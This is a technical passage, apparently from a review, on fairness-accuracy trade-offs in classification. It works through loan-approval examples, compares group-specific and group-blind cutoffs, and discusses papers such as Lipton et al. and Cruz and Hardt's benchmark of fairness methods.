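An error curve is **convex** if it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. As the limit on the gap tightens, closing each further point of gap therefore adds at least as much error as closing the one before. Zeng and colleagues use the bounds on the slope to prove convexity for demographic parity and other measures based on a single rate. Menon and Williamson gave a shorter proof in 2017 that mixes two rules.

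Suppose rule A is the most accurate with a disparity of at most 4 points, and rule B is the most accurate with at most 10. For each applicant, the lender tosses a coin and uses A for heads and B for tails. Every rate under this mixture, including the error rate, is halfway between A's and B's. The gap between the groups is also halfway between the two gaps, so its size is at most 7 points, the average of 4 and 10. If the two gaps run in opposite directions, they partly cancel and the disparity is even smaller. The most accurate rule with a disparity of at most 7 points can't have more errors than the mixture, so its error rate is at most the average of A's and B's. The same argument works with a biased coin for any other limit between 4 and 10 points.

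The argument also works for equalised odds. The gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates are each at most the average of A's and B's, so the same bound holds for the mean of the two gaps and for the larger one. The proof holds for any distribution of scores, provided the lender may decide at random. This condition matters mainly for equalised odds, since a limit on a single rate requires no random decisions when scores vary smoothly.

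Convexity lets an auditor who knows the accuracy at two gaps calculate a minimum accuracy for any gap between them. In the worked population, accuracy is 96.2% at a gap of 17.0 points and 93.1% at a gap of zero, so halfway between, at 8.5 points, it must be at least 94.7%. The actual accuracy there is 95.1%.

Ratios are an exception, and Menon and Williamson warn that their proof does not cover them. Suppose one rule approves 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 0, a ratio of 0.6, and another approves 10% of each, a ratio of 1. An even mixture of the two rules approves 30% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, a ratio of 0.67, which is below the halfway value of 0.8. A frontier plotted against the four-fifths ratio can therefore curve the other way in places, even if the same rules give a convex curve when plotted against the difference in approval rates.

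### What makes the fall steeper

**Few people near the cutoff.** The flat part of the frontier is short when hardly anyone has an uncertain outcome. This is true of the worked population, where repayers and non-repayers are seven units apart on the $x$ scale. If they were four units apart in each group, many more applicants would have middling scores. The table compares these two cases with that of a lender who predicts every outcome perfectly.

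| | Gap in approval rates at the start | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at demographic parity | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four units apart | 19.3 points | 85.2% | 83.8% | 1.4 points |
| Seven units apart | 17.0 points | 96.2% | 93.1% | 3.1 points |
| Perfect prediction | 16.7 points | 100% | 95.8% | 4.2 points |

With the weaker feature, the lender closes a wider gap and loses less than half as much accuracy. A small loss of accuracy can therefore be a sign that the scores were not very informative. This isn't an argument for using poor predictors, since the lender with better information is still more accurate at parity.

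With perfect prediction, accuracy falls steadily from the start, because every score is 0 or 1 and each reversed decision adds one full mistake. Approving defaulters in the smaller group closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy, 0.25 points for each point of gap closed. Menon and Williamson show the same pattern with an invented distribution in which a single feature determines both the outcome and the group. In every version of it that has a trade-off, the trade-off is a straight line. The line becomes a curve when they replace the certain outcome with a probability that rises gradually with the feature.

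Demographic parity requires equal approval rates regardless of who repays, so it reduces accuracy more when the groups' repayment rates are further apart. In the example population, the rates are one half for group 0 and two thirds for the other group. If group 0's rate were also two thirds, the most accurate rule would approve both groups at the same rate, and parity would not reduce accuracy. If it were one quarter, the approval gap would start at 42.4 points. To close it, the lender would have to approve more than half of group 0's non-repayers, and accuracy would fall from 96.4% to 86.9%. The gap would be larger than in the example, and closing each point of it would also reduce accuracy more on average (0.22 percentage points, up from 0.18), because the lender would run out of uncertain cases early.

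Equalizing rates usually reduces accuracy less when one group is small, because each decision has a large effect on that group's rate. This advantage disappears when the lender already accepts almost everyone in the small group. Suppose 98% of group 1 repay, with the rest of the population unchanged, and the lender wants equal opportunity. The true positive rates start at 99.8% in group 1 and 96.0% in group 0. Of every 1,000 applicants, 125 are repayers in group 0, and the lender refuses only five of them, all with low scores. By the time group 0's cutoff has fallen to 0.14, the lender approves about six defaulters for each additional repayer.

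Lowering group 1 then loses no more accuracy than raising group 0, and the lender eventually refuses group 1 applicants who have an 89% chance of repaying. Closing a gap of 3.8 points lowers accuracy from 98.5% to 97.5%, and λ reaches 0.64 at the end, far above group 0's total share of applicants.

Unequal predictability matters most for equalised odds. In the worked population, the two groups' ROC curves coincide, and by exact calculation full equalised odds lowers accuracy by only about 0.05 percentage points. Tang and colleagues report that accuracy in this population falls gradually at first and then steeply when each group has its own rule, but any such pattern is too small to matter to a lender.

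Accuracy falls much more if the centre of group 0's non-repayers moves from −1 to 2. They are then only four units below that group's repayers, and the score predicts repayment less well in group 0 than in group 1. The table follows the frontier from the most accurate rule to full equalised odds. Disparity is the average of the two gaps, and each pair of rates gives the true positive rate first.

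| Disparity | Accuracy | Rates in group 1 | Rates in group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.6 points | 93.2% | 97.4%, 6.0% | 84.1%, 15.9% |
| 7.6 points | 91.8% | 99.4%, 15.9% | 84.1%, 15.9% |
| 5.1 points | 90.0% | 99.7%, 22.8% | 89.5%, 22.8% |
| 0 | 84.9% | 89.5%, 22.8% | 89.5%, 22.8% |

Between the first two rows, the lender lowers group 1's cutoff and approves more of that group's defaulters until the false positive rates match. Next it lowers both cutoffs together, which raises group 0's true positive rate while keeping the false positive rates equal. Group 1's true positive rate is still ten points higher, and no pair of cutoffs can remove the difference without losing much more accuracy, so the lender has to decide some of group 1's cases at random.

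In this last stretch, the lender turns away about 51 more of group 1's repayers per 1,000 applicants and approves the same number of its defaulters. Each one-point reduction in disparity, the average of the two gaps, requires lowering group 1's true positive rate by two points. Group 1's repayers are half of all applicants, so accuracy falls by exactly one percentage point.

Over the whole frontier, accuracy falls from 96.3% to 85.4% in group 1 and from 84.1% to 83.4% in group 0. The share of group 0's repayers who get loans rises from 84.1% to 89.5%, but most of the accuracy loss comes from worse decisions about group 1, which the lender can predict better. Collecting better information about group 0 would address the underlying cause, the lender's weaker predictions for that group, and could both raise accuracy and reduce disparity.

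### When the start is not flat

A graph of accuracy against the permitted disparity often has a level stretch where the most accurate rule already meets the limit. In the worked population, a limit of 25 points does not reduce accuracy because that rule has a gap of 17. Menon and Williamson derive a formula for the length of this stretch, which is longer when the features that predict the outcome are weak predictors of the group. The flat start, where accuracy falls slowly, begins where the level stretch ends, and it can be missing for several reasons.

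When the scores take few distinct values, the frontier is a chain of straight segments. Suppose the highest score among the people the lender refuses in group 0 is 0.4, and the lowest among those it approves in group 1 is 0.7, so nobody's score is close to 0.5. Reversing decisions in group 0 loses the least accuracy. Accuracy falls at a rate of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 until the lender has approved everyone in group 0 with a score of 0.4. If the next score down is 0.2, the rate then rises to 0.15. Menon and Williamson prove that when the features have finitely many values, finding the best rule is a linear program, a problem in which both the goal and the limits are weighted sums. Such chains are typical of linear programs. To exclude this case, Sharma and colleagues assume that no noticeable share of a group has exactly the same score.

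Points in the middle of a segment require random decisions among people with the same score. If the lender may not randomise, only scattered points remain. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives a small example in which a random rule meets demographic parity with an error of 3/8, lower than that of any non-random rule that meets it. For organisations that must use a non-random rule, *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) describes how to derive one from a random rule, at the risk of losing some accuracy or slightly breaching the fairness limit.

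The slow initial fall in accuracy also depends on starting from the most accurate rule. Accuracy may rise at first if the starting rule is worse. In the worked population, moving from the shared cutoff of $x = 5$ to the best cutoff for each group raises accuracy from about 92% to 96.2% and cuts the equalised odds disparity from 23 points to under 2. The shared cutoff was not on the frontier, so this improvement doesn't show that there is no trade-off.

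Badly estimated scores can also make accuracy fall faster at first. If group 0's applicants with a reported score of 0.5 really repay only 30% of the time, each extra approval just below the cutoff adds about 0.4 mistakes on average. Lowering group 0's cutoff to close the gap then reduces accuracy from the start, at an initial rate of 0.1 per unit of gap closed instead of zero. Raising the cutoff would improve accuracy but widen the gap.

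A restriction on the permitted rules can also remove the flat start. Suppose company policy forbids any cutoff below 0.6. The most accurate permitted rule then uses 0.6 for both groups. The lender can't lower group 0's cutoff, and raising group 1's reduces accuracy by 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 per unit of gap closed, starting with the first refusal. But if the lender can adjust the permitted rules smoothly and the best one is not at the edge of what is allowed, small changes still barely reduce accuracy. Even then, the proof of convexity may fail, because a mixture of two permitted rules may not be permitted.

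Finally, the frontier's shape depends on how one measures loss and disparity, so the same population can give a curve with a flat start under some measures and a straight line under others. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) measures disparity by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the groups' predictions to make their distributions identical. The frontier is then a straight line. The best compromises move each group's predictions part of the way towards a common distribution, and both the added error and the remaining disparity are distances along that path. Moving a tenth of the way removes a tenth of the disparity and adds a tenth of the error that moving all the way would add.

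### A steep slope is not a jump

On a steep stretch, tightening the limit half as much loses about half as much accuracy, so a lender can always keep some accuracy by stopping slightly earlier. At a jump, even the smallest tightening lowers accuracy by a fixed amount.

When the lender may use group membership and decide at random, the best achievable accuracy can't drop suddenly as the disparity limit tightens. Suppose the best rule under a limit of 5 points is 90% accurate. The lender also has some rule with no disparity, even if its accuracy is only 50%. If the lender applies the first rule to a randomly chosen 99% of applicants and the second to the rest, the disparity is at most 4.95 points and the accuracy is 89.6%. Applying the second rule to a smaller share keeps the disparity below 5 points and brings the accuracy as close to 90% as the lender likes, so the best accuracy can't fall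 to 80% as soon as the limit drops below 5 points.

This argument rules out a jump at every limit above zero, but not at zero itself, where there is no fairer rule to mix in. For demographic parity, a direct repair rules out a jump there too. A lender with a gap of one percentage point can close it by randomly approving some of the people it had refused in the group with the lower approval rate. If that is group 0 in the worked population, the repair changes the decisions for 0.25% of all applicants, so it lowers accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points. This maximum loss shrinks to zero as the gap does.

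If random decisions are allowed, the true and false positive rates that the lender can reach in each group form a region that includes its own edge. As the equalised-odds limit tightens towards zero, the best rules' rates for the two groups converge on a single point. Both regions contain this point because they include their edges, so the lender can reach it exactly in both groups. Accuracy is a weighted sum of the rates, so it approaches its value at exact parity without a jump.

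For demographic parity and equal opportunity, the slope also has an upper limit, because it equals λ and the search for λ only goes up to a maximum value. For equal opportunity in the worked population, that limit is 0.5, the share of all applicants who are repayers in group 1.

Tang and colleagues also describe the curve for separate rules as continuous, however steep it becomes. They find a sudden drop in accuracy only when both groups must share one rule.

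## One cutoff per group against one shared cutoff

Tang and colleagues classify frontiers by whether accuracy or fairness changes suddenly along them. They measure fairness as one minus the disparity, where disparity is the average of the two equalised-odds gaps. As a lender demands more fairness, accuracy may fall smoothly, or it may drop suddenly for a tiny gain in fairness. In the other direction, fairness may drop suddenly for a tiny gain in accuracy. Both quantities may also jump at the same point.

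Their Lemma 1 rules out any sudden loss of fairness, with or without a jump in accuracy. In their account, accuracy can still collapse if an applicant's other features only partly reveal group membership. When those features reveal it completely, one model can treat the groups separately, and they find that the frontier is continuous except under conditions they think are hard to meet.

Two examples use the worked population of loan applicants. In Example 1, each group has its own rule, and the curve is continuous. In Example 2, everyone faces the same rule. Fairness at first improves with little loss of accuracy, then accuracy drops abruptly by more than 0.2, and after that it declines roughly in a straight line. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the flexibility of optimising each group's rule separately. That is broadly right, but exact calculation gives different results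 in both examples.

### The two examples recalculated

With separate cutoffs, there is almost no trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because the feature predicts repayment equally well in both groups. Imposing full equalised odds moves the cutoff on $x$ from 6.10 to 6.21 for group 1 and from 2.50 to 2.21 for group 0. Fairness rises from 0.983 to 1, while accuracy stays at about 0.962.

The shared cutoff behaves very differently.

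| Shared cutoff on $x$ | Accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 5.16 (most accurate) | 0.919 | 0.766 |
| 4.50 | 0.913 | 0.776 |
| 1.00 | 0.769 | 0.656 |
| −1.17 | 0.688 | 0.776 |
| None (approve everyone) | 0.625 | 1.000 |

Lowering the cutoff from 5.16 to 4.5 raises fairness by one point and lowers accuracy by about half a point. The gap in false positive rates is widest at a cutoff of 1, halfway between the two groups' non-repayers, and the gap in true positive rates is widest at 8, halfway between their repayers. Between these two cutoffs, fairness is best at 4.5. To do better than 0.776 on fairness, the lender has to move the cutoff well below 1 or well above 8.

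Lowering the cutoff to about −1.17 loses less accuracy than raising it. At −1.17, for every 1,000 applicants, the lender approves 312 of the 375 who will default, compared with 57 at the 4.5 cutoff. Raising the cutoff would require a value above 10.17 and give an accuracy of at most 0.61, which is worse than approving everyone.

All the cutoffs between −1.17 and 4.5 are off the frontier, so accuracy falls from 0.913 to 0.688 in one step. This matches the drop of more than 0.2 that Tang and colleagues report. If the 2 in their N(10, 2) were a variance rather than a standard deviation, the drop would be about 0.28. Beyond the jump, nearly all repayers in both groups and nearly all of group 1's non-repayers have loans. The only gap left to close is among group 0's non-repayers, who are an eighth of all applicants. Each further point of fairness therefore lowers accuracy by roughly a quarter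 of a point, which is why their curve ends in a straight line.

Tang and colleagues add that the rule harms both groups when the sharp decline occurs. This is true if harm means fewer correct decisions, since accuracy falls from 92% to 67% in group 1 and from 89% to 73% in group 0. But more repayers get loans in both groups, so whether a given applicant is worse off depends on how defaulting on a loan affects the borrower.

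### What Theorem 2 guarantees

Tang and colleagues' Theorem 2 puts a ceiling on accuracy after the lender has pushed fairness too far. Let $T^f$ be the fairest of the sensible shared rules, and let $T_0^*$ and $T_1^*$ be the best rules for group 0 and group 1, each applied to everyone. Any rule $T$ that "over-pursues" fairness, which here means going beyond $T^f$, satisfies

$$\mathrm{Acc}(T)\;\le\;\min\bigl\{\mathrm{Acc}(T^f),\;\max\{\mathrm{Acc}(T_0^*),\,\mathrm{Acc}(T_1^*)\}\bigr\}.$$

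The theorem makes three assumptions. $T^f$ must approve some people and refuse others. It must also be "well-defined", meaning it agrees with both groups' best rules wherever those rules agree with each other. In the worked population, a well-defined rule approves everyone above 6.10 and refuses everyone below 2.50, but can decide either way for the people in between. Finally, the pattern of gaps must be the same under every well-defined rule. For example, group 1 might always have the higher true positive rate and the lower true negative rate, as it does here under any shared cutoff.

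In the worked population, $T^f$ is the cutoff of 4.5, with an accuracy of 0.913. Applying group 1's best cutoff to everyone gives 0.907, and applying group 0's gives 0.840, so the ceiling is 0.907. That is only 0.006 below the accuracy of $T^f$, while the accuracy just past the jump is 0.688. The theorem therefore establishes that accuracy must fall but gives very little indication of how far. An auditor who used the ceiling to judge whether a lender had gone too far would miss most of the loss in accuracy.

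The theorem also needs an assumption that Tang and colleagues state only when they introduce their examples. Any two approved applicants must be connected by a path of approved applicants, and likewise for refused applicants. With one feature, this means a single cutoff. They defend the requirement by arguing that disconnected regions would amount to different criteria for different people.

Without it, the ceiling doesn't hold. Suppose the lender approves everyone above 5 and also everyone below −5, an unreasonable policy that the theorem as stated doesn't exclude. Its accuracy is 0.916 and its fairness is 0.782, both higher than with the 4.5 cutoff. The people below −5 are nearly all non-repayers from group 0, so lending to them raises that group's false positive rate and narrows the gap, but adds about three bad loans per 1,000 applicants.

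A related problem affects Lemma 1, whose proof takes a rule at a supposed break in the frontier and replaces its decisions for some applicants with those of the most accurate rule. The resulting rule may have several cutoffs, which Example 2 doesn't permit. If accuracy had two separate peaks as a single cutoff moved, a small gain in accuracy could require moving the cutoff from one peak to the other, with a large loss of fairness. So the lemma holds when a lender may freely change decisions for a few people at a time, but that freedom would also remove the jump in accuracy.

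Tang and colleagues also propose eliminating the trade-off by first correcting imbalances in the data and then transforming the data until the same cutoff is best for both groups. In the worked population, the second step would subtract 4 from $x$ for every member of group 1. A single cutoff of 2.21 would then achieve full equalised odds with an accuracy of 0.962. But the lender has to know who belongs to group 1 to make the subtraction, and the decisions are the same as those from separate cutoffs of 6.21 for group 1 and 2.21 for the other group.

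### Removing the jump

The jump comes from using one fixed cutoff for every applicant. Suppose the lender instead tosses a coin for each applicant, applies the 4.5 cutoff on heads and approves the applicant on tails. Fairness is then 0.888 and accuracy is 0.769, each halfway between its values under the two rules. The best single cutoff with the same fairness is −2.5, and its accuracy is only 0.654.

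The lender can reach every point on the straight line between the two rules by changing the odds of the coin, which closes the gap in the frontier. Each point of fairness gained along that line lowers accuracy by about 1.3 points, which is still a large loss. The lender would also struggle to justify the coin toss to an applicant with a good record who was rejected because of it.

The lender doesn't need the coin if it records $x$ to enough decimal places. It can apply the 4.5 cutoff when the last digit is even and approve everyone whose last digit is odd. This rule uses neither chance nor group labels, yet its error rates are almost the same as the coin's. It works because it no longer has a single cutoff. With coarser features, this method fails and the lender needs real randomness. In the small example from *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, the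 only non-random rules that meet demographic parity are approving everyone and approving no one, and each is wrong half the time.

Random mixing also helps lenders who use separate cutoffs. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, start from each group's ROC curve and fill in any dents with straight lines, which represent random choices between two cutoffs. They pick the best target rates inside the resulting regions, then reach them by randomising between cutoffs within each group, changing as few of the original decisions as possible. On two standard datasets, one on reoffending and one on income, they met approximate versions of three fairness conditions at once, with a loss of accuracy close to the theoretical minimum.

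### Rules that use the features but not the group

A shared cutoff is only the simplest group-blind rule. A lender can still use the other features in any way if it can't use group membership, whether because the law or a contract forbids it or because the lender doesn't know the applicant's group when it decides. The families of rules are nested. For example, every shared cutoff on $x$ is also a pair of separate cutoffs with equal values.

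If the lender knows the population exactly, allowing separate cutoffs therefore can't make its best result worse. This isn't guaranteed when the lender relies on estimates from limited data. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) uses the nesting to work out the group-blind case in full and then derive the case with known groups as a special case.

Zeng and colleagues derive the best group-blind rule in their Corollary 4.11. Write $\eta(x)$ for the chance that an applicant with features $x$ repays, averaged over the groups. For demographic parity, the lender approves when

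$$\eta(x) > \frac12+\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{P(\text{group 1}\mid x)}{p_1}-\frac{P(\text{group 0}\mid x)}{p_0}\right),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the groups' shares of all applicants. The lender needs group labels in its historical data to estimate the two probabilities, but not when it decides on a new applicant.

Since the two membership probabilities add up to one, the right side of the formula is the average of the two separate cutoffs for the same λ, weighted by the applicant's chance of belonging to each group. At λ = 0.1, a lender that knows the groups uses score cutoffs of 0.57 for group 1 and 0.30 for the other group. An applicant with $x = 5$ has a 61% chance of being in group 1, so the group-blind cutoff for that applicant is 0.61 × 0.57 + 0.39 × 0.30, or about 0.46. The applicant's averaged score is also about 0.46, just high enough for a loan. Without any fairness term,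 the cutoff would be 0.50 and the lender would refuse.

The group-blind rule adjusts the cutoff in proportion to how strongly a person's features indicate their group. If the features identify the group perfectly, the rule is identical to separate cutoffs. If they carry no information about the group, the fairness term is zero for everybody, and the formula cannot change the groups' approval rates relative to each other.

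The same reasoning also applies to equalised odds, with one multiplier for each of the two gaps. The table gives the highest accuracy that each kind of rule can reach in the worked example's population.

| Largest disparity allowed | Separate cutoffs | Any rule based on $x$ alone | Random choice between two shared cutoffs | One shared cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 96.2% | 91.9% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
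| 20 points | 96.2% | 91.1% | 88.4% | 68.0% |
| 10 points | 96.2% | 87.7% | 75.5% | 65.1% |
| Zero | 96.2% | 78.2% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Allowing any group-blind rule recovers a good part of what the shared cutoff loses, and the resulting frontier has no jump. But the rules are strange. At zero disparity, the best one approves applicants with $x$ below about −2 or between about 4 and 12, and refuses everyone else, including those with the highest $x$.

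Refusing applicants above 12, who are nearly all repayers from group 1, brings that group's true positive rate down to group 0's. Lending to applicants below −2, who are mostly non-repayers from group 0, raises that group's false positive rate. But the rule makes no sense for the applicants themselves. A member of group 0 with $x = 3.5$ has an 85% chance of repaying and gets no loan, while another member of the same group with $x = -3$ will almost certainly default and gets one. Separate cutoffs never reverse the order of two applicants from the same group in this way.

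### Proxies in place of the label

Rules like this turn up in practice, though usually in milder form. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) studied methods that use the group label to train a model but not as an input to the finished model. These methods are appealing because the finished model formally treats everyone alike and the groups' results come out closer together. Lipton and colleagues call them "disparate learning processes", and they argue that these methods give lenders and employers the worst of both worlds.

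Lipton and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that replacing any group-blind rule with separate cutoffs that approve the same share of each group never lowers accuracy. The gap and the ratio between the approval rates stay the same. Accuracy is at least as high for the same reason as in Wilms and Heitz's swaps within a group, and it is equal only if both rules make the same decisions. The theorem covers measures based on approval rates, and they say it doesn't directly apply to equal opportunity.

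Lipton and colleagues illustrate the effect on people with invented hiring data. Men have 11 years of experience on average and women have 5, and past employers hired on experience alone. The data also include hair length, which had no influence on hiring but differs between men and women. They trained a model on 70% of the 2,000 cases, using a method by Zafar and colleagues that limits disparity without taking sex as an input.

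On the remaining cases, the model nearly equalised hiring rates by favouring long hair, with women hired at 105% of the men's rate. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and hired some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have qualified them. No real employer would knowingly include hair length, as the paper concedes, but a model with hundreds of inputs may well include one with a similar effect.

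The second experiment used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme at a large American university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling 25% of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted sex only weakly. A model using them scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Even so, the fairness method relied on that evidence. It changed 43 test applicants from admission to rejection, including 5 women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. Many of the applicants it newly admitted were men whose other features resembled those of women. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes the incentive this creates. Such a method can reach demographic parity by favouring applicants in sub-fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction,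 over applicants in machine learning. A policy meant to help women then disadvantages those who want to work in male-dominated fields.

With no fairness constraint, the women's admission rate was 71.4% of the men's. The group-blind method raised this to 77.6%, and separate cutoffs raised it slightly more, to 78.3%, with the same accuracy. The group-blind method could not exceed 77.6%, but separate cutoffs reached about 100% while losing less than one additional percentage point of accuracy.

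Lipton and colleagues then repeated the comparison on five public datasets. They required the separate cutoffs to match the accuracy of the group-blind method. The ratio in the table is the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's.

| Dataset | Accuracy without and with the group-blind method | Ratio with no constraint | Ratio, group-blind method | Ratio, separate cutoffs |
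|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.85, 0.85 | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Marketing | 0.89, 0.89 | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit | 0.82, 0.74 | 88% | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee attrition | 0.87, 0.86 | 65% | 69% | 100.4% |
| Customer attrition | 0.80, 0.79 | 49% | 84% | 100.2% |

These results overstate the harm of leaving out the group label. On the credit data, the group-blind method had worse accuracy and a worse ratio than the unconstrained model, and on the income data it lowered the ratio without improving accuracy. An optimal group-blind rule could not do that, since it could always copy the unconstrained model. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from one training method, which replaces the fairness limit with an approximation that is easier to compute. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the theorem. On the marketing data, the group-blind approach worked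 well.

In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher (2024) studied predictions of a number, such as a salary, that must have the same distribution in both groups. They proved that the best group-blind prediction depends only on the expected outcome given the features and an estimate of how strongly those features point to one group or the other, so the features act as a proxy for group membership. Earlier work had established the equivalent for yes-or-no decisions. They also proved that the best prediction doesn't always rank people in order of their expected outcomes.

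With ordinary cutoffs, a strict employer would also reject anyone whom a more lenient one rejects. Divol and Gaucher show that optimal group-blind rules can violate this, so an employer may reject a candidate when it accepts many people but accept the same candidate when it accepts few. When that happens, an employer cannot get the best decision at every level of strictness just by moving the cutoff on a single fair score.

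If an optimal group-blind rule amounts to a guess about group membership, a model could make that guess explicitly. *Taking Advantage of Multitask Learning for Fair Classification* trains one model to predict the sensitive group from the other features, then passes the predicted group to a second model that has a separate component for each group. In tests on income data and criminal records, this method matched the accuracy of the best model that used the true group label, and fairness improved.

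The paper describes the approach as treating different individuals equally, because two people with the same features get the same decision whatever their real groups. This is also true of the hair-length model. Lipton and colleagues would say the approach treats groups differently by an indirect route, and they warn that such methods give developers a reason to add features that predict the group but have no bearing on the outcome. Guessing the group openly at least lets an auditor check how often the guess is wrong and for whom.

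### How much the missing label costs

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, give the most precise account of how much accuracy is lost by using a group-blind rule. They use the multiplier λ, which measures the points of accuracy lost per point of disparity removed. For equal opportunity with known groups, λ never exceeds a fixed maximum, however tight the disparity limit. For a group-blind rule, the only general guarantee is that λ is at most $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the disparity allowed, and some populations come close to that bound. With a limit of 2 points, λ could therefore be as high as 50, though only over a very short stretch of the frontier.

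An invented example shows how this can happen. Two groups are the same size, and the lender knows only whether an applicant has a steady job. In both groups, 90% of applicants with steady jobs repay, compared with 10% of those without. Steady jobs are slightly more common in group 1, at 52%, than in group 0, at 48%. Lending only to applicants with steady jobs is 90% accurate and leaves a gap of 4 percentage points in approval rates.

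A lender that knows each applicant's group can close the gap by also approving one in thirteen of the group 0 applicants without steady jobs, which lowers accuracy to 88.4%. A lender that doesn't know the groups can narrow the gap only by giving less weight to whether applicants have steady jobs. To close it completely, it must approve people with and without steady jobs at the same rate, which lowers accuracy to 50%. The multiplier is 0.4 when the lender knows the groups and 10 when it doesn't.

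The feature in this example barely predicts group membership. Even with such a weak proxy, and so little disparity to remove, how much accuracy is lost by making group-blind predictions fair depends on whether the information about the group can be separated from the information about the outcome. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) found this in simulations that required the average prediction to be the same for both groups. Removing the signal about the group had no effect on accuracy when that signal had no value for predicting the outcome. But when the two signals were aligned, removing one destroyed nearly all the useful variation in the predictions (1.01 out of a possible 1.12 or so), even where the features explained only 1% of the variation in group membership.

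Hou and Zhang also calculated the lowest possible error rates for a simulated population with five features, under a limit on the gap in true positive rates.

| Largest gap allowed | Error with the group label | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 15.5% | 21.7% |
| 14 points | 15.7% | 23.5% |
| 8 points | 16.1% | 26.3% |

Tightening the limit from 20 points to 8 adds 0.6 percentage points of error when the lender uses the group label and 4.6 when it doesn't. Even at the loosest limit in the table, the group-blind lender's error is 6 percentage points higher.

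The group label can matter much less on real data. Hou and Zhang took sex as the sensitive attribute in the Adult dataset, American census records often used to test predictions of whether someone earns more than $50,000. Their method had an error rate of about 15% with or without the label, at every limit on the gap from 10 points down to 4. Limiting the gap barely affected accuracy even for the group-blind model, so adding the label could recover little. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) reports a larger difference between models with and without the labels on COMPAS, a set of records on defendants in Florida, than on the other dataset tested. The paper's explanation is that COMPAS is small, which makes it hard to estimate both the outcome and the group from the features.

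## Tests on benchmark data

The proofs that favour a separate cutoff for each group assume that the lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying. A real lender has only a model's estimates, so some other method might lose less accuracy. **Pre-processing** methods change the training data so that a model trained on it treats the groups more alike. **In-processing** methods add a fairness limit or penalty to the training. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, write that hundreds of papers have claimed to improve on group-specific cutoffs, and they trained 11,000 models to check these claims.

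### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt took most of their data from the 2018 American Community Survey, a census survey. The five tasks are to predict a person's income, employment, health coverage, commuting time or change of address. Each task has between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows. Race is the sensitive attribute. They ran every task with four groups (White, Black, Asian and Other) and again with White and Black people only, which makes ten scenarios. An eleventh uses a medical survey of 49,075 people in three groups. They left out COMPAS, a dataset of Florida defendant records, because other researchers had found serious measurement errors in it.

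For each scenario they trained 1,000 models of four standard types: gradient boosting (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They trained each type alone and with each compatible fairness method, from a set of two pre-processing and three in-processing methods. That gave 20 combinations, and they trained each with 50 random settings. They measured disparity as the larger of the two equalised-odds gaps, taken between the two groups furthest apart.

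Cruz and Hardt think two errors distorted earlier comparisons. The first was comparing methods at different levels of disparity. Most fairness methods stop short of exact parity, while researchers usually set the cutoffs to reach it, partly because popular software had no option for partial parity. A rule with a gap of 5 points will often be more accurate than a rule with no gap, whatever methods produced them. The second was comparing methods that used different underlying models. If a fairness method uses gradient boosting and the cutoffs are applied to a weaker model's scores, the fairness method may be more accurate because of the boosting.

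**Unprocessing** corrects for differences between underlying models. It takes a model trained to be fair and chooses the cutoff for each group that makes its decisions as accurate as possible, with no regard to fairness. Suppose a lender is comparing a model produced by a fairness method, which has 80% accuracy and a disparity of 3 points, with an ordinary model, which has 82% accuracy and a disparity of 15 points. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the fair model's accuracy only to 81%, the ordinary model has the better scores. It will probably still be more accurate than the fair model after the lender adjusts its cutoffs to reduce its disparity to 3 points. If unprocessing raises the fair model's accuracy to 83%, the fairness method has found better scores, and the lender can apply group-specific cutoffs to those scores instead.

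The whole test went like this:

1. Train the 1,000 models on 60% of the data.
2. Unprocess all of them on another 20%, and pick the single most accurate one.
3. On the same 20%, find that model's best cutoffs for every disparity limit from zero upwards, in steps of one point.
4. On the last 20%, compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models.

A linear program finds the cutoffs for a partial limit. For each group, it selects a pair of true and false positive rates on or below the group's ROC curve, minimising total error while keeping the gap between any two groups within the limit. Some pairs require a random choice between two cutoffs, so "group-specific cutoffs" here includes some randomisation when the limit is tight.

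In all 11 scenarios, the curve from the one selected model matched or beat every other model at that other model's level of disparity. "Matched" means within a 95% confidence interval, so a few other models may lie slightly above the curve, as some would by chance when a thousand are tested on one test set.

The selected model always used gradient boosting. It was plain gradient boosting on income and health coverage with four groups, but on commuting time, employment and change of address, a fairness method had helped to train the model with the most accurate scores. The result therefore supports applying cutoffs to the best scores available, though a lender may have to try some fairness methods to find them. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may explain part of these methods' success. The two slowest methods took ten to a hundred times as long to train as plain gradient boosting,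 whereas the linear program usually took a few seconds.

Some scenarios are weak tests. On employment and change of address, the best two-group models had a disparity below one point before adjustment, so almost any method would look good there. The most accurate income models left more to correct, with disparities of 16 points for two groups and 38 for four. The medical data gave wide confidence intervals, and the comparison covered only five other methods, those with usable public code.

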